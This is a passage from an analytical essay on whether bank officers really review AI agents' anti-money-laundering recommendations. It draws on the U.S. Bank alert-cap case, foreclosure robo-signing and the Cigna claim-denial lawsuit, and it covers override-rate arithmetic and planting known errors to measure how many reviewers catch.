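Bank regulators examined 14 mortgage servicers in late 2010. *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (which regulated savings banks), describes understaffing, poor training and "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines". In April 2011 the regulators took formal enforcement action against all 14, ordering each to have an independent firm review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and to compensate borrowers it had harmed.

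The regulators also found that, in the roughly 2,800 files they reviewed, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Where an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the error was typically less than $500 and favored the borrower about half the time. Reading every affidavit would therefore usually not have changed the outcome.

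But a few of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, because the borrowers had legal protection from military service, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had agreed with the servicer to make lower payments. A signer who checked only the amount owed could easily have missed all of these. The regulators couldn't estimate how many such cases there were, because they had looked at a small sample and hadn't traced each loan's full payment history.

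In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion agreement with the five largest mortgage servicers, according to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). The five were Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally, GMAC's parent. The $25 billion covered other loan servicing abuses as well as robo-signing.

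### The alerts that U.S. Bank didn't examine

U.S. Bank also had more work than its staff could do, but it reduced the number of cases instead of the time spent on each. The details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate.

From 2004 the bank used monitoring software that scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank had the system produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of examining every transaction that scored above a level indicating real risk. The bank lowered this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the alerts from the six busiest of its 22 separate detection rules. In June 2013 its report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, perhaps including some duplicates, and investigators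 reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank knew it was missing suspicious activity because it regularly tested alerts just below the cut-off. By October 2009 investigators had examined 47 of these, and 17 had led to SARs. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer reported this rate to the chief compliance officer as 26%, though 17 of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 an employee reported that over the past year the rate had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. So some of the alerts U.S. Bank was not investigating were about as likely to warrant a SAR as the cases other banks investigated fully, 42% of which led to SARs in the 2018 survey described earlier.

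U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer expected 47% more SARs than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and asked for a meeting. When nobody answered, the officer wrote again in April 2010, and the bank hired two investigators several months later. In 2012 it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An OCC examiner also repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the level of monitoring on the number of staff.

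In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests because they kept finding suspicious activity that nobody had time to investigate. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers involved would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it.

A new anti-money-laundering officer then ordered the bank to end its fixed limit on scored alerts. The bank replaced the limit with a minimum score, but chose one that would still produce about 500 alerts a month. A bank can do the same with an agent by calling its cut-off "risk-based" when it set the cut-off based on the number of reviewers.

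Time pressure also affected an alert that did reach an analyst. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, whose illegal payday-loan business used the bank. The analyst asked the branch to explain them, and an employee there replied that he was hesitant to contact such a valuable customer. With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without getting an explanation or filing a SAR. A jury later convicted Tucker of money laundering and other crimes.

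After the OCC intervened, the bank reexamined six months of transactions without the old limits, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs covering $719 million. In February 2018 the authorities imposed penalties totaling $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). The largest part was a $528 million forfeiture under an agreement with the Justice Department (Federal Reserve, 2018). The penalties also covered the bank's failure to report Tucker promptly and to monitor Western Union transfers by non-customers.

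*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, in the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, states that the volume of alerts and investigations "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". Because of the word "solely", banks can still consider staffing when they set thresholds, as every bank must. U.S. Bank could have defended a threshold if its tests had found almost no suspicious activity below it.

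An agent can remove the need for a cap on alerts because it can investigate all of them. But if a person must approve each result, the bank is limited by how many results its reviewers can check. Suppose an agent had investigated all 57,000 customers on the wire report and recommended SARs on 2% of them. Someone would have had to approve or reject 1,140 reports, and the bank would also have needed a way to check the other 55,860 cases.

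### A health insurer's 1.2 seconds

The best-known allegation that people approved an algorithm's output without reading the files comes from health insurance, not banking. In July 2023, members of Cigna's health plans sued the company over PxDx, its software for comparing medical procedures with diagnoses. According to Radiology Business, they alleged that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours in total.

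California requires a doctor to review the patient's file before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. The plaintiffs allege that doctors signed off on denials in batches, according to the Becker's article *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. If so, the average is misleading, because a doctor who signs off on a whole batch with one click may not look at any of the files.

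Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Neither reply establishes how long the doctors spent on each claim.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let the rest proceed. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then. The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure is still an allegation. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

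The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. If so, appeals would reveal very few mistakes. Banks can rely even less on complaints to reveal rushed reviews, because customers don't know that a SAR exists.

### What a reviewer can read in 480 minutes

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer with 40 cases has 12 minutes for each, one with 80 has six, and one with 240 has two.

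Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on the file. Suppose the file on Calder Tile Imports contains a list of 60 transactions and 2,400 words of text, including the agent's summary, the owner's explanation and the sender's company documents. Reading the text at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed, takes 10 minutes. Looking at each transaction for three seconds takes another three, and writing a sentence of reasons takes two. The review therefore takes at least 15 minutes, without any time to think, look something up or phone the owner.

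| Cases a day | Time for each | What the reviewer could do with Calder's file |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15 minutes | Read everything once and write a reason |
| 40 | 12 minutes | Read the text and two-thirds of the transactions |
| 80 | 6 minutes | Read 60% of the text and no transactions |
| 240 | 2 minutes | Read a 480-word summary |
| 400, as at GMAC | 72 seconds | Read about 290 words |

The actual times are even shorter, because nobody reviews cases for a full eight hours. If breaks and meetings take two hours, a reviewer with 40 cases has nine minutes for each.

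A bank may reach such numbers without deciding to shorten anyone's review. Suppose an investigator handles eight cases a day, spending 40 minutes on each gathering records and 20 minutes deciding what they mean. The bank then buys an agent that halves research time, as FNBO says its agents do. Each case now takes 40 minutes, so the investigator can finish 12 a day and still have 20 minutes for each decision. But a manager who has heard that the agent "halves the time" may double the target to 16. That allows 30 minutes per case, with 20 for gathering records and only 10 for deciding.

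An investigator who gathers the records also reads them and may notice something odd. If an agent does all the gathering, the reviewer needs more time to understand the case, so even an unchanged 20 minutes would be less adequate than before.

### Quotas, time floors and samples

The simplest remedy is to stop setting approval quotas for individual reviewers, because a reviewer who has to approve 80 cases a day will avoid rejecting any that would take an hour to rebuild. But abolishing quotas would change very little if the bank still expected an empty queue every evening. Wells Fargo's noon deadline put as much pressure on its signers as a quota would have.

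A time floor is the minimum time a review should take. If the bank programmed its system to refuse faster approvals, it would know only that each file had been open that long, and reviewers would waste time on easy cases, such as a sanctions alert that a birth date resolves in a minute. A floor is more useful for planning staff. If the agent produces 80 files a day and each needs at least 15 minutes, the bank needs 1,200 minutes of review a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. If it keeps only one reviewer and enforces the floor, 48 files will go unread every day, which has the same effect as U.S. Bank's cap.

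Sampling by risk gives reviewers more time for each file because they read fewer of them. Suppose an agent closes 2,400 alerts in ten working days, and 24 of the closures are wrong. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each closure and catches 10% of the mistakes will find two or three. In the same time, the reviewer could read 320 files for 15 minutes each and might catch half the mistakes in them. If those files are the 240 riskiest, which contain half of all the mistakes, and a random 80 of the others, the reviewer will find about six. But if the risk ranking is no better than chance, the reviewer will find fewer than two, which is worse than skimming every file.

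This approach suits only decisions the bank doesn't reserve for people, because nobody reviews the other 2,080 files. The bank should record the decisions on those files as the agent's rather than put an employee's name on them.

The random part of the sample serves the same purpose as U.S. Bank's tests below the cut-off. Those tests worked well, but the people who saw the results had no power to hire anyone. A bank should decide in advance what result will force a change. For example, it could commit to lowering the cut-off or adding staff if more than 5% of the sampled closures should have led to SARs. It should also send the results to its internal auditors, so that the department whose budget is at stake can't simply end the tests.

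### Comparing agents with what people really did

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that human review was already hurried. Michael Wigley's office at HSBC received about 40 internal reports each working day, long before banks had agents to write them. Even a rather careless agent that examined all 57,000 customers on U.S. Bank's wire report would probably have found more crime than investigators who looked at fewer than 100. It would be unfair to reject that agent for falling short of an ideal investigator who reads every page.

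The right comparison for an agent is therefore what the bank's staff actually did before, though improving on that isn't always enough. U.S. Bank's old system broke the law, and an agent that found twice as many suspicious customers might still have left thousands unexamined.

A bank also has to know its past practice, and its written procedures and employees' memories are not reliable guides. For three months before deploying the agent, it could record which documents reviewers open, how long they spend on each type of case, and how often they ask for more information. If it waits until the agent is running, it can compare the new reviews only with an estimate like Stephan's five to ten minutes.

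## What an override rate can show: a worked example and planted errors

A bank that records how its officers review an agent's recommendations can calculate an override rate, the share that officers reject or change. The rate depends on the agent as well as the officers, so a manager could be wrong to suspect rubber-stamping at 0.1% or to feel reassured by 5%.

### What belongs in the log

Suppose an agent had recommended closing Calder's case without a SAR, and the BSA officer had disagreed. A useful log entry would look like this:

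| Field | Entry for Calder Tile Imports |
|---|---|
| Agent's recommendation | No report. Contractors now pay in cash, and the wire was a refund |
| Who went first | The officer decided before seeing the recommendation |
| Evidence opened | All 60 transactions and the owner's email |
| Time spent | 17 minutes |
| Officer's decision and reason | File. "No invoices for the cash, and no earlier payment to Tavrin for it to refund" |
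| Later outcome | After a month, a federal agent asked for the supporting documents |

Software can record which evidence an officer opened and how much time they spent. An officer can open a document without reading it, but these records can show that someone approved a file without opening anything.

The log should separate changes to the outcome from changes to the wording. An officer who corrects a date in a draft has changed the agent's work but agreed with its conclusion, and a bank that counts such edits as overrides will look more vigilant than it is. The log should also record which version of the agent made each recommendation, because a software update can change the agent's error rate.

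### Two reviewers with the same rate

The override rate combines the agent's error rate, *e*, and the share of errors the reviewer catches, *d*, with a third quantity, *f*, which is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 2% of them wrong. One reviewer reads the files, catches 80% of the errors and overturns 0.5% of the correct recommendations. Another overturns 209 recommendations at random without reading the files.

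| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors overturned, out of 200 | 160 | About 4 |
| Correct recommendations overturned, out of 9,800 | 49 | About 205 |
| Total overrides | 209 | 209 |
| Override rate | 2.09% | 2.09% |
| Wrong outcomes after the review | 89 | About 401 |

Without review, there would be 200 wrong outcomes. The careful reviewer cuts that number by more than half and the random one doubles it, but a manager who looked only at the override rate couldn't tell them apart.

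Low rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose two banks each have an override rate of 0.5% across 10,000 cases. At the first, the agent makes 50 errors, and the officers catch 45, miss five, and wrongly overturn five correct recommendations. At the second, the agent makes 500 errors, and the officers catch 50, miss 450, and overturn no correct recommendations.

A high override rate may mean that the agent performs badly or that the reviewers do, as in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, where most of the advice people overrode was correct.

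With a separate estimate of *e*, the bank can use the override rate to set an upper limit on *d*. Correct overrides can't outnumber all overrides, so *d* can't be higher than the override rate divided by *e*. If an independent audit finds that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and officers override only 0.5% of its recommendations, they are catching at most a quarter of its errors. The bank can use this calculation to detect weak review but not to confirm good review, because the random reviewer would pass it.

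It also helps to split overrides by direction, as lenders do. Open Risk Manual, a reference site on risk management, uses the term "high-side override" for rejecting a customer or loan that the system would have accepted. The nearest equivalent here is reporting a customer whom the agent would have cleared. If nearly all of an officer's overrides are of this kind, the officer may be finding the agent's mistakes or just avoiding blame for a missed report.

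### The rates that have been published

Banks and their suppliers have published few figures, and those are hard to interpret. Revolut executive Cetin Duransoy said the company's AI monitoring performs "statistically significantly better" than human reviewers, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*. Revolut's investigators now work only on higher-risk cases, so the remaining cases have no override rate if nobody reviews them.

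SymphonyAI, which sells compliance software, reports that its sanctions agents and a client's investigators agreed on more than 98% of cases in a trial. The company calls this evidence of "remarkable accuracy", but nearly all sanctions hits are false. If 99 in 100 were false, a program that dismissed every hit would agree with a perfect investigator 99% of the time. A bank should ask the vendor how often its agents and the investigators agreed on the true matches.

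The most informative figures come from American probation officers, who supervise people convicted of federal crimes. A scoring system sorts these people into four levels by their risk of being arrested again. An officer can override the level with a supervisor's approval. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found that officers overrode 9.4% of 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. About 98% of these overrides moved the person to a higher level.

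Over the next year, 4.2% of the low-risk people whom officers had moved to the highest level were arrested again, compared with 4.0% of the low-risk people whose level officers did not change. Among people whom the system itself had put at the highest level, 32% were arrested again. The original scores therefore predicted arrests much better than the officers' changes did, even though a supervisor had approved every change.

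This doesn't prove that the officers were wrong. They contacted the low-risk people they had moved to the top level about three times a month, compared with once a month for those they hadn't moved, and the extra contact may have prevented some crimes. About half of all the overrides involved sex offenders, whom court policy recommends placing at the highest level while officers assess them, so those overrides followed a rule and were not really predictions. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction*, a larger study of 259,571 people, nevertheless reached a similar conclusion, judging by its title.

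The probation data also show why a log needs reasons in the reviewer's own words. Officers had labeled 3,121 overrides as discretionary, but Cohen and his coauthors analyzed the written explanations and found that 45% rested on one of the listed policy reasons. Other officers counted evidence twice by citing a person's criminal record or drug use, which the score already included. Ilse Vermaat's bank nearly made the same mistake with its three suspicion reports.

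### What supervisors ask for

The OCC (2011) advised US banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the results, and warned that a high override rate often means the model needs revision. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced this advice in April 2026, doesn't mention overrides.

Some other countries have binding rules. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to document, justify and approve each override of a model, and to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to track separately how overridden credit ratings perform. The Emirati rule, like the old American advice, treats frequent overrides as a fault in the model. With agents, a bank should worry at least as much about an override rate that is low because staff aren't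 reading the files.

No US, UK or EU supervisor appears to have required banks to report override rates in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist for EU institutions, described earlier. An examiner could still ask for the rate under the performance monitoring part of the OCC's November framework.

Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) predicts that the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will request alert volumes, false positive metrics and disposition rates (the shares of alerts a bank closes or escalates). Sayari sells software for this work, so its forecast is partly marketing. Even if the forecast is right, these figures wouldn't show how often a person disagreed with an agent.

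### False threats in real luggage

A bank can measure *d* more directly by planting deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Many airports already test baggage screeners this way. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener could work for years without learning whether they would notice one. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener soon learns the result. Frequent test images also counter the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear.

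Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90% (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The score is only meaningful if the false threats look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays, compared with 8% for bags. Screeners may therefore catch some false threats by noticing bad editing, and would do worse against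 a real weapon.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for people who approve important decisions at AI companies, which would measure the share of deliberately flawed proposals they override. They cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. They warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They say no AI company has published such a test of the people who review what its AI monitors flag.

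### Planting an error in a customer's file

Before planting an error, a bank has to know the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing that answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and then introducing a single known error. For a case like Calder's, two experienced investigators could read the records without seeing any agent's output and agree that the bank should report.

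A tester then copies the file and changes the customer's name, in case the officer remembers the original. The tester removes the Tavrin wire from the agent's summary, changes the recommendation to "no report needed" and puts the copy in an officer's queue. The account statement still shows the wire, so an officer who opens it can find the omission. The tester counts the error as caught only if the officer's reason for rejecting the recommendation mentions the wire. Otherwise an officer who rejected files at random would sometimes get credit.

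If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 80%. With so few tests, the 95% interval, or the range of values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 67% to 89%. If an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, reviewers would miss between 22 and 66 of them. Catching 160 of 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%.

Fifty tests are enough to distinguish a careful team from one that approves everything, but not to rank individual officers. If five officers share the tests equally and one catches eight out of ten, that officer's true catch rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, so it would be unfair to discipline someone on that result.

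The planted errors must also include omissions, and the bank should score these separately because an average *d* can hide poor detection of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

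Litvak didn't measure false positives, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored 100. A bank has the same problem if it measures only *d*. Research on baggage screening, such as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, therefore distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether there is a threat and whether the screener reports one. A bank can estimate *f* most simply by having someone else reexamine the overrides.

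Together, the two measurements also give the agent's error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, and a second look confirms that 160 of their 209 real overrides were right. The agent then made about 200 errors (160 ÷ 0.8), and the reviewers missed 40. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. If the reviewers catch only half of the real errors, the agent made 320 and the reviewers missed 160.

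Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, because the bank can use only cases with a clear right answer, and many SAR decisions don't have one. The bank should therefore treat the measured *d* as an upper estimate and give a poor score more weight than a good one.

### Keeping the test out of the real work

The most serious danger is that a planted case leads to a real report. If an officer approves a false recommendation to file and the system sends it, the bank has told the police something it knows to be untrue, perhaps about a real person. The filing software should check every report against a hidden list of test cases and block any that match. Software that handles payments and account closures should do the same.

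Inventing a customer is safer than altering a live case. If the bank uses a live case, the real version must go to another officer at the same time, because the 30-day deadline keeps running. The tester also has to intercept any calls or emails, since a conscientious officer may ask the customer about a payment that never happened. Agents that learn from reviewers' edits should never learn from test cases.

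Reviewers will look for patterns, and may notice that test files arrive on Mondays, contain too few documents, or concern customers who don't appear in the bank's other systems. The airport study suggests using full files, because the screeners noticed fewer flaws in images of cluttered bags. A bank could also ask reviewers afterwards whether they had recognized the test. If they recognized half of the planted errors they caught as tests, the score is weak evidence of how well they do their ordinary work.

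Officers should know that the bank plants errors, though not when. An officer who reviews 40 cases a day would see about one a week if the bank planted 50 in every 10,000 cases. Telling officers about the tests is fairer than testing them in secret, and may make them read more carefully. But any extra care that comes from the tests may disappear when they stop, so the bank can't run them for a month and rely on the result for years.

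A bank could also compare the share of errors officers catch in ordinary work with the share they catch when asked to look for errors. If they catch 45% in ordinary work and 80% when asked, they know how to find the errors, and the bank should look at their workload before sending them for more training.

The bank should not set a target for overrides. If it required every officer to override at least 2% of recommendations, the random reviewer would meet the target while doubling the number of wrong outcomes. A maximum would force officers who reached it to approve recommendations they believed were wrong. Even a target for catching planted errors can backfire if officers start rejecting anything unusual, so the bank should always look at *f* as well.

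### Checking the decisions afterwards

Planted errors are artificial, so a bank should also look for real mistakes. In a blind second review, another officer decides a sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first officer's decision. A sample of 500 approved recommendations would contain about two errors if the careful reviewer had approved them and about ten if the random one had. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing the sample takes 125 hours. Reexamining 30 overrides takes less than eight hours and would expose the random reviewer almost at once, since about 23 of the careful reviewer's overrides would be right, compared with probably none or one of the random reviewer's. But this shorter test would miss an officer who makes a few good overrides and approves everything else unread.

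The second officer can also be wrong, so the bank needs to know how often officers disagree when neither has used an agent. It should also send disagreements to a third person before counting them as errors.

Later police requests provide a different kind of evidence. If the police ask for the documents behind a SAR, the report was probably useful. The lack of a request is much weaker evidence, since they may not have had time to read the report. For decisions not to report, a bank can watch for subpoenas and section 314(a) requests that name customers it has cleared. One such request may be a coincidence, but several about customers cleared by the same officer would be a good reason to reopen that officer's other cases.

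A lender doesn't normally see how the applicants it rejects would have repaid. FICO, which sells credit scores, suggests in *Model Management Best Practices* that a lender whose staff reject many applicants whose scores would qualify them should approve a small portion of them anyway, to find out whether the rejections were justified. A bank could similarly keep a few low-risk customers whom a reviewer wanted to drop, with limits on their accounts. It couldn't reasonably file SARs as a test, because it would be reporting people it didn't suspect.

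Reversals on appeal can reveal bad account closures, but only when the customer complains, and a customer whose account the bank wrongly kept open has no reason to. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first review was nominal, because the customer may have produced new invoices. But if the invoices were already in the file and the log shows that the first reviewer never opened them, the review was nominal.
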